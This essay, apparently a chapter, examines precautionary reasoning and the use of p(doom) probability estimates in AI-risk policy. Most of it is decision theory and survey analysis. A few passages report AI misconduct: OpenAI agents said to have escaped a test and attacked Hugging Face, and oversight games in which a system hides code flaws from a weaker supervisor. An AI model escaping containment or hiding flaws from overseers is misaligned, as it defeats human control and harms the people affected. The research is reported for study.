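Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that there are risks on all sides. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he says a government that tried to be cautious about everything would have to forbid every possible step, "including no step at all". A regulator who bans a drug until its maker proves it safe protects people from side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people seldom notice this because each culture concentrates on a few dangers and ignores the rest. He had earlier called the failure to consider a regulation's wider effects "system neglect" (Sunstein 2003).

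The objection defeats the broadest form of the principle, but it doesn't show that the risks on the two sides are equal. Sunstein himself defends precautions against the worst disasters. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) he gives three reasons for special care: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and the probabilities may be unknown. The first reason relies on expected value, so this version of the principle corrects how people use probabilities rather than replacing them.

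*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) offers a separate rule for harm that cannot be undone. Under this rule, regulators who know little about how large or likely the harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The adviser who wanted to make and store the swine flu vaccine in 1976 was proposing something similar. An option is worth buying only if there will be time to use it, so regulators still have to judge how fast the danger could arrive.

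By 2024 Sunstein had settled on a rough comparison of stakes to decide when to use maximin. He finds the rule attractive when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little. When the worst cases are similar and one option has much larger possible benefits, he would choose that option. In one of his examples, a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein thinks a government could reasonably allow the technology.

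Most people would agree, and the break-even probability explains why. Allowing the technology has a positive expected value if the chance of the good outcome is above

$$\frac{10}{2{,}000 + 10} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Someone who finds the decision easy presumably believes that the good outcome is at least that likely. If she had strong evidence that the good outcome was almost impossible, the choice would stop being easy. Comparing the stakes means she doesn't need a precise probability, but she still needs to know whether the good outcome is likely enough.

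### Ranges

Someone who can't defend a single probability may be able to defend a range. The betting definition of a degree of belief extends easily to ranges. A woman who can't name one fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens might buy it for £10 or less, sell it for £40 or more, and refuse to trade in between. Her probability is then 10 to 40 per cent.

If a precaution has a break-even probability of 5 per cent, she should take it, and if the break-even probability is 50 per cent, she shouldn't. At 20 per cent her range gives no answer, and she needs another rule. She could be cautious and use the top of the range, but then she is acting on a single probability of 40 per cent. Her decision would also depend heavily on where the range ends, and she may find it no easier to defend 40 per cent against 30 than to defend a single figure.

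An old suggestion for people who know nothing about the odds is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary. In the dam example, the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. If they are "it fails" and "it holds", the chance of failure is one in two. Splitting the first into "it fails on the left" and "it fails on the right" raises the chance to two in three, though nobody has learned anything about the dam.

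Followers of Leonard Savage would say that methods for deciding without a probability are unnecessary, because people's choices reveal one whether or not they admit to it. Anyone who declines the billion-dollar precaution behaves as if the danger were below 0.1 per cent. Sunstein accepts that probabilities can be inferred from choices, but adds that the same can be done for his two Labradors, who make decisions about cars and mysterious noises. The probabilities inferred from the dogs' choices would not be a sound basis for policy.

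Savage's followers are right that a government has to act as if the probability were on one side of the threshold or the other but, as Sunstein points out, its choice is no evidence of which side the probability is actually on. A range at least shows the limits of the evidence, which a single figure inferred from a choice hides.

### Belief and Plausibility

A range of probabilities can be wide because experts have conflicting evidence or because they have hardly any, and the range alone doesn't show which. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends two measures that help distinguish these cases. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, on a scale from zero to one. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

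His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star on it and two are blank. You know that one side in six has a star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. You know that two sides have no star, so the Plausibility of a star is

$$1 - \tfrac{2}{6} = \tfrac{4}{6}.$$

If someone asked you for a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. That answer assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, which may be false. The gap between the two measures, 1/6 and 4/6, is 3/6, the share of the die that you haven't seen. Once you have seen all six sides, both measures equal the ordinary probability.

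Unlike probabilities, the Belief that something will happen and the Belief that it won't can add up to less than 100 per cent. If a witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses a man of murder, the Belief in the man's guilt is 80 per cent. But the Belief in his innocence is zero, not 20 per cent, because the chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence that the man is innocent.

Lohn uses this to reinterpret a dispute about AI. In one study, a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a concerned group put it at 25 per cent. He shows that both could have the same Belief, 0.05 per cent. The sceptics would have a good deal of evidence that there will be no catastrophe, and the concerned group would have almost no evidence either way. This is only a possibility, because the researchers didn't ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and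 how strong it is against one. Lohn wants policymakers to ask both questions.

Those are good questions, but the calculations that follow are less helpful. Suppose one expert is 15 per cent confident that a catastrophe will happen and another is 20 per cent confident. An analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe, and then choose a rule for combining the two experts' judgements.

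| How the analyst treats the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| As evidence against | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| As evidence against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In the last two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives catastrophe a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. The same two statements can produce a Belief of 3 per cent or 32 per cent. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is not true if they have read the same papers.

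Lohn calls these varied results an important shortcoming. He accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify something nobody can know. He defends them mainly as a better way to think and communicate.

Belief and Plausibility figures may still mislead readers. A danger nobody has studied has a Belief near zero, which sounds reassuring, and a Plausibility near 100 per cent, which sounds terrifying. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may prompt more aggressive policy, but a figure can be high only because nobody has looked for evidence against the danger. The two measures are also not always enough to decide on a precaution. If a precaution against a star breaks even at a probability of 10 per cent, both the Belief of 1/6 and the Plausibility of 4/6 justify it. If it breaks even at 50 per cent, only the Plausibility does, and the decision-maker is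 no better off than the woman with a range.

### Planning Lima's water

Robust decision making, a method designed for deep uncertainty, starts with the plans. Analysts simulate how several plans would perform in many possible futures, without saying how likely each future is. They look for the conditions in which each plan fails, and then for a plan that does acceptably well in as many futures as possible, even if it is not the best plan in any of them.

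*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) applies the method to Lima, a desert city of almost ten million people that gets about six millimetres of rain a year. The city's water company, SEDAPAL, had planned 12 projects by 2040 at a cost of $2.3 billion, including reservoirs, desalination plants and tunnels through the mountains, and was considering two more for $400 million. It had based the plan on past rainfall and recent growth, but two thirds of the glaciers that feed the city's main river had disappeared. Rainfall in the mountains might rise or fall, and nobody knew how many people would move to the city.

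Kalra and colleagues tested combinations of the 14 projects against many futures with different river flows and levels of demand, and considered the possibility that some projects would prove impossible to build. They found that SEDAPAL did not need all of the projects and could save a quarter of the investment, more than $600 million. They identified a group of projects to start at once because it would be useful in any future. The company would postpone the others and build them only if certain "signposts" appeared, such as falling river flows or fast-growing demand. They also found that even the complete plan couldn't guarantee enough water in every future, which directed attention to pricing and reducing demand.

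The company could reach this impressive result without anyone settling how the climate would change. But the $600 million is a projected saving, and it doesn't show that the smaller plan will supply enough water. The signposts also have to appear early enough for the company to respond. If a tunnel takes ten years to build, the company must start while the river still has ten years of adequate flow left.

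Kalra and colleagues did not weight the futures by probability, but they had to choose which futures to simulate. A plan that works in 90 out of 100 futures looks robust. If the analysts add 100 very dry futures and the plan fails in all of them, it works in only 45 per cent, although nothing about Lima has changed. The percentage therefore means little unless someone has judged which futures are plausible enough to include. *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru*, a later study, shows that this is a practical problem. It reports that the 2015 analysis concentrated on long-term trends in climate and demand and considered only projects to increase supply. It also reports that SEDAPAL's plan had not specifically examined how the company would cope with droughts. The later study therefore tested the company's drought plan separately and proposed additions to it.

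Planners face similar choices on coasts. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) applies robust decision making to large building projects that rare but severe floods could damage. Once such an analysis has found the futures in which a cheaper plan fails, planners still have to decide whether to pay to guard against them. They can at least work out how likely those futures would have to be to justify the expense. For example, if spending an extra $600 million would prevent a water shortage that cost $6 billion, the break-even probability is 10 per cent, and planners can ask hydrologists whether the chance of such a shortage is clearly above or below that.

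## What do probability figures do in the argument over AI?

Planners in Lima can ask hydrologists whether a water shortage is clearly more or less likely than 10 per cent, because there are decades of river records. There are no such records for human extinction caused by AI. Researchers' estimates of its probability, often called p(doom), range from below 0.1 per cent to above 90 per cent, so they fall on both sides of almost any break-even probability. People still quote them to warn the public, to argue about regulation and sometimes just to learn each other's views on AI risk.

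### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the best-known surveys since 2016, asking AI researchers how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the fourth round, published in September 2026, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group collected the answers in December 2024, 21 months before publication. It had emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

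Opinions varied widely. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the previous round in 2023, surveying 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered the same question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. In the next round the median doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose by only two percentage points. People favour round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

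Nine in ten of the people invited to the latest round did not answer, and worried researchers may have been keener to reply. The AI researcher Paul Christiano worked out how much this could matter in a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an illustrated summary of the 2023 results. He supposed that worried people were three times as likely to answer as everyone else. If a share s of all researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, their share of the answers would then be

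$$\frac{3s}{3s + (1 - s)}.$$

About 40 per cent of the answers in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten or higher. With a bias this strong, that would correspond to slightly under 20 per cent of all researchers, and the 51 per cent in the latest round would still correspond to about 26 per cent. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Those researchers' answers could move the result either way.

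The wording of the extinction question seems to matter little. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions used in 2023 produced a median of 5 per cent and the other produced 10. But wording matters a great deal for questions about timing. In the latest round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same chance of every occupation being automated by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a gap of more than 69 years in earlier answers. People who give such different dates for two similar events may not have firm views about extinction either.

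In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, spent months trying to persuade each other. Few of them changed their minds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

| Group | Event | Median | Other results |
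|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | a quarter gave 1% or more |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | middle half gave 0.25% to 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | mean 18.3% |

The survey medians are higher partly because the question covers more outcomes and has no deadline. Smaller polls show a similar spread of opinion. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about the chance of extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low, and a third group thought too little was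 known to estimate it.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer matched that of the human researchers in the latest survey. This adds little evidence about the risk, because language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about p(doom).

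Researchers who think catastrophe is fairly likely do not all want AI to slow down. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Faster and slower each got 34 per cent, and the current pace got 29 per cent. If the same people answered both questions, at least a sixth of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more without preferring a slower pace. Some may think that slowing down would let a less careful country take the lead, and others may find a 10 per cent risk bearable. The second group may be falsely reassured, but the survey doesn't show how large it is.

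### One name for many disasters

People who exchange figures for p(doom) often have different events in mind. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several, including AI killing everyone within ten years, AI killing everyone within two hundred years, and everyone dying shortly after someone builds an AI as capable as a human.

A reader's reply to *Stop talking about p(doom)* shows how a p(doom) figure can mislead. Alice says hers is 90 per cent, meaning that people will probably lose control of their future. Bob says his is 5 per cent, meaning that AI probably won't kill everyone. Bob also thinks a loss of control is 95 per cent likely, but he accepts that in exchange for having AI. His low figure falsely reassures Alice, who takes it to mean that he thinks AI is fairly safe.

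Estimates from September and October 2026 are just as hard to compare. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

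If the yearly risk were constant, 10 per cent over a decade would be about 3 per cent over three years, which makes Williams's figure more than 20 times Hubinger's. But only Williams assumed that nobody would act, so they may disagree about how dangerous AI is, or only about what governments will do.

Some people state their estimates far more precisely than they can justify. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* gives its figure to two decimal places, though its author had put the figure at 3.38 per cent about a year earlier. An estimate that rose about fivefold in a year is too uncertain for that precision. A range of 3 to 30 per cent, which includes both figures, would have been more honest.

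### Yudkowsky's five objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, dislikes the term p(doom), though many people assume that he invented it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons.

He objects first that a useful figure must be conditional on what people do. He also says that people with the same number may have very different ideas about the future, and that forcing a rough intuition into a number may damage the intuition. He adds that most people lack the training to state such a number meaningfully. Finally, he thinks people use the number as a "weird astrological sign" that shows which group they belong to.

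The second problem applies to words at least as much as to numbers, because two people who are both "very worried" may expect quite different things. The third has some support from the experiment in which security professionals who estimated in numbers were more overconfident than those who used words. A few hours of training could help with the fourth. The fifth is a fair complaint about how people talk, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

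The first objection matters most for false reassurance, because p(doom) has the same flaw as the dam's overall figure of one in six. Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent in an unrestrained race to build AI and at 2 per cent with careful development, and is 90 per cent confident that governments will require careful development. Her p(doom) is then about 7 per cent. An official who hears this figure may conclude there is no need to regulate, although it is low only because she expects officials to regulate.

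Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, reasoned similarly in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He thought the underlying risk was quite high but was optimistic because he expected people to unite against the danger if it became serious. He may be right, but if everyone relies on this response, nobody has much reason to start it, as in the games where players expected others to pay the last few euros.

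Estimates that compare policies are more useful. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. With practical precautions, only five remained above 10 per cent, including the risks from weapons and cyberattacks and from the concentration of power.

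The experts evidently believe that precautions would help, which a single overall figure would not have shown. But the count doesn't show how much precautions would help, because a fall in risk from 11 per cent to 9 per cent counts the same as a fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. These disasters are also far smaller than extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute now makes conditional forecasts too. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give roughly a 25 per cent chance that two more of the world's largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. A forecast conditional on the speed of progress is less useful to a government than one conditional on policy, unless the government can control the speed.

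Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Several readers objected that this question is also vague. They said it doesn't specify which government would adopt the policy, and that several measures might work together even if none was sufficient alone. One asked whether "prevent" means reducing the chance to 10 per cent, 1 per cent or zero. Another compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

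A person who answers Yudkowsky's question still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how likely the policy is to work. Naming a few policies and giving the probability of catastrophe under each would be clearer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, comes close to this by claiming that catastrophe is nearly certain if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Unlike Dupuy's prophecy, this claim leaves the future open, because people can decide not to build such AI.

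### Are the estimates too unreliable for governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor object even to careful estimates of p(doom). An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents, and an astronomer can also point to the laws of motion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who estimate the risk from AI can do neither, because nothing like it has happened before and no theory predicts how people will develop and govern the technology. Their estimates are therefore guesses, and readers trust them too much because they are used to numbers that come from a real method.

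They don't object to companies or academics using such guesses, but they think governments owe people a better reason for restricting their actions. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would heavily burden some companies and researchers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can show skill at this kind of forecasting. They imagine two forecasters, one perfect and the other identical except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts for the perfect one to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead. The number is so large mainly because the two forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those, the ones with a true probability below 1 per cent, would separate the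 two forecasters. Someone could run that test. But Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they argue that a person who predicts rare floods or bankruptcies well may have no special insight into AI.

Some suspect that most estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which makes it safer to guess high.

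These are good reasons for suspicion, but people who earn a living by building AI also have a reason to believe that it is safe. And if nobody can estimate the risk, the low figures are as unreliable as the high ones. A minister who rejects the researchers' 10 per cent as guesswork should not take reassurance from the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent.

The low figure isn't very comforting even if she accepts it. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 30 million lives. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the 30 million is also a guess, because it is calculated from one. But they accept that a 10 per cent chance over a few decades would make AI a top priority, so their disagreement with the alarmed researchers is about the evidence.

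### Complacency or needless alarm?

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that probabilities frighten governments into bad policy. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed its question, and reports a concern that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Isaac King fears the opposite, that numbers make the danger easier to dismiss. Extinction by AI sounds strange to most people, and so does a probability for something that has never happened. People who hear both together tend to call the number made up and ignore the warning. He points out that campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of nuclear war and climate change without relying on such figures, and he recommends plain phrases such as "it's risky". He calls his argument speculation based on many online debates.

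Hubinger's estimate of "greater than 10%" in September 2026 is evidence against the view that such figures reassure people. It made headlines just after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and few journalists treated a 90 per cent chance of survival as good news. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" but admitted that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

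Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The probability figure should not get the credit for this, because concern had been growing since July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

The figures may also reassure some readers. A Bloomberg article, available in Greek on Insider.gr, gives two answers to the question of whether AI will kill us all. The preferred answer is that nobody knows. The second is "probably not", with a warning that the chances remain disturbingly high. Someone who remembers only "probably not" will miss that warning and may feel safe despite a serious risk of catastrophe.

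People may do little about a danger even when nobody has given them a low probability for it. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent chose "somewhat" or "very" likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) asks why people who believe this go on using chatbots. One plausible answer is that giving up a chatbot would make almost no difference to the risk. People who feel helpless may behave like people who feel safe, so this poll isn't evidence that probabilities reassure people.

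### What a number can reveal

The best defence of p(doom) figures is that they show disagreements that vague words hide. When Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, debated the former White House adviser Dean Ball on the programme Doom Debates, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90 per cent and Ball put his below 0.1 per cent. Without figures, both could have said that they took the risk seriously. Their estimates differ by a factor of at least 900, which explains much of why they wanted different policies.

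A gap this large can't show why they disagree, or even whether they disagree about the evidence. It might come from different definitions of doom, different expectations about governments, or different ways of treating ignorance, which Lohn's Belief and Plausibility would reveal. But it gives the audience a reason to ask why, and *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends using the figure to start that conversation. It describes asking employees of AI companies for their figures, then explaining the arguments for worrying to anyone who says less than 1 per cent, and discussing with anyone who says 80 per cent what that person should do. It also accepts that the term has many faults, opposes its spread, and says that two people who already know the subject should discuss something else.

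Verbal alternatives to probability figures have the same weaknesses as the "serious possibility" that Sherman Kent's colleagues reported in 1951. In September 2026, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Readers could take that to mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent. In October, Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 per cent found this "very plausible" and 33.3 per cent "somewhat plausible". Readers can't tell from these answers whether this group is more worried than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey.

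Words without figures can still work well when people want to agree on a priority. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People whose estimates of that risk differ widely could all sign it. But the statement doesn't help a government decide how to divide its money among the three risks.

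Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found a reasonable compromise between giving an exact probability and giving none. He once refused to tell an interviewer his p(doom), because he wasn't confident in his answer and thought that asking for such numbers made them seem more important than they are. In September 2026 he said there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A minimum is a weaker claim than an exact figure, but it is enough to justify any precaution that would be worth taking at a 10 per cent risk.

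### Company heads who go on building

Some of the people who give high figures run the companies that build the technology. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that year that the chance of annihilation was about 20 per cent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, declined to give a number because it would suggest a precision that doesn't exist, but thought the risk was probably not negligible.

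A company head can sincerely believe that AI carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe and still decide to keep building it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 25 per cent if every company races, 24 per cent if one drops out, and 5 per cent if they all slow down together. A company that drops out alone loses its business and lowers the risk by only one percentage point, whereas slowing down together would lower it by 20. Each company may therefore keep racing even though it would prefer to slow down if the others did too.

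A company head may claim that the risk would rise if a careful company left the race to careless ones. This is a convenient claim for anyone who wants to continue, but it isn't absurd. Nanda reasons similarly about himself and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving, by contrast, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and that each could simply stop.

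To settle this, one would need to know how a company's decision changes the risk, and "25 per cent" doesn't include that information. Journalists who ask a company head for his p(doom) could instead ask what it would be if his company stopped, and if all the companies did.

A bare probability also doesn't show whether the speaker finds the risk acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which most of the participating national security professionals put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of continuing to pursue global leadership in AI. An official who considers a 1 per cent risk intolerable and another who draws the line at 10 per cent can both give that answer, and it is more useful to a government than either figure alone. However, the survey didn't include the rest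 of the public, who would also bear the risk.

### The Compton constant

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the risk instead of guessing it. In May 2025 he told The Guardian that each company should work out a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI. He hoped that agreement between several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

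The name refers to Arthur Compton, who reportedly set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. It is a weak precedent because the figure seems to have had no real calculation behind it.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated how often weaker AI systems could successfully supervise stronger ones. They used four games, including one in which a system hides a flaw in computer code and another tries to find it, and rated the players on a scale like the one used for chess. They estimated that a supervisor with a general rating 400 points lower than the stronger system's would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debating game but only about 9 to 14 per cent in the other three, even with intermediate systems to help.

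Tegmark's own estimate for the Compton constant is above 90 per cent if companies race to build AI that matches humans at everything. Deriving that number from the games requires further assumptions. A supervisor could miss a flaw in one game without losing control of the world, and a company might refuse to run a system so much stronger than its supervisor.

The formula for doubtful arguments applies here too, but here doubt lowers the estimate, whereas in the collider case it raised it. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that Tegmark's argument is sound, and would put the risk at 10 per cent if it isn't. Her estimate is (90 + 10)/2, or 50 per cent. That is much lower than Tegmark's 90 per cent, but still far too high to ignore.

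A calculated figure still has one advantage over a number that someone guesses in an interview, because critics can test the games, change the size of the gap and check each assumption. If companies published such calculations, the list of ways in which supervision fails would probably be more useful than the final probability, as it was with the Reactor Safety Study.

### Ratings and thresholds

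AI companies usually describe the danger from a particular model in words. In a 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low" but not negligible risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic set out its evidence in detail, which most people don't do when they state a p(doom).

Readers can't tell whether a "very low" risk means one in 50 or one in a million. If a company changed its rating from "very low" to "low", readers would learn that the risk had gone up, but not whether it had doubled or increased a hundredfold. Giving a numerical range, with reasons for it, would solve most of this problem, even if the range were very wide.

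Companies also use thresholds, which don't require them to estimate the chance of extinction. A company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which protections it will add if a model has them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules.

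In both cases the company treated its ignorance as a reason for more care, whereas TEPCO had responded to a doubtful tsunami estimate by asking for another study. Such a threshold works only if the company tests for the right abilities and keeps to its own rules under commercial pressure. It also has to address a specific danger, since nobody can rule out every danger. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test of whether it helps people make a weapon, which they can't do with someone's estimate of the chance of extinction.
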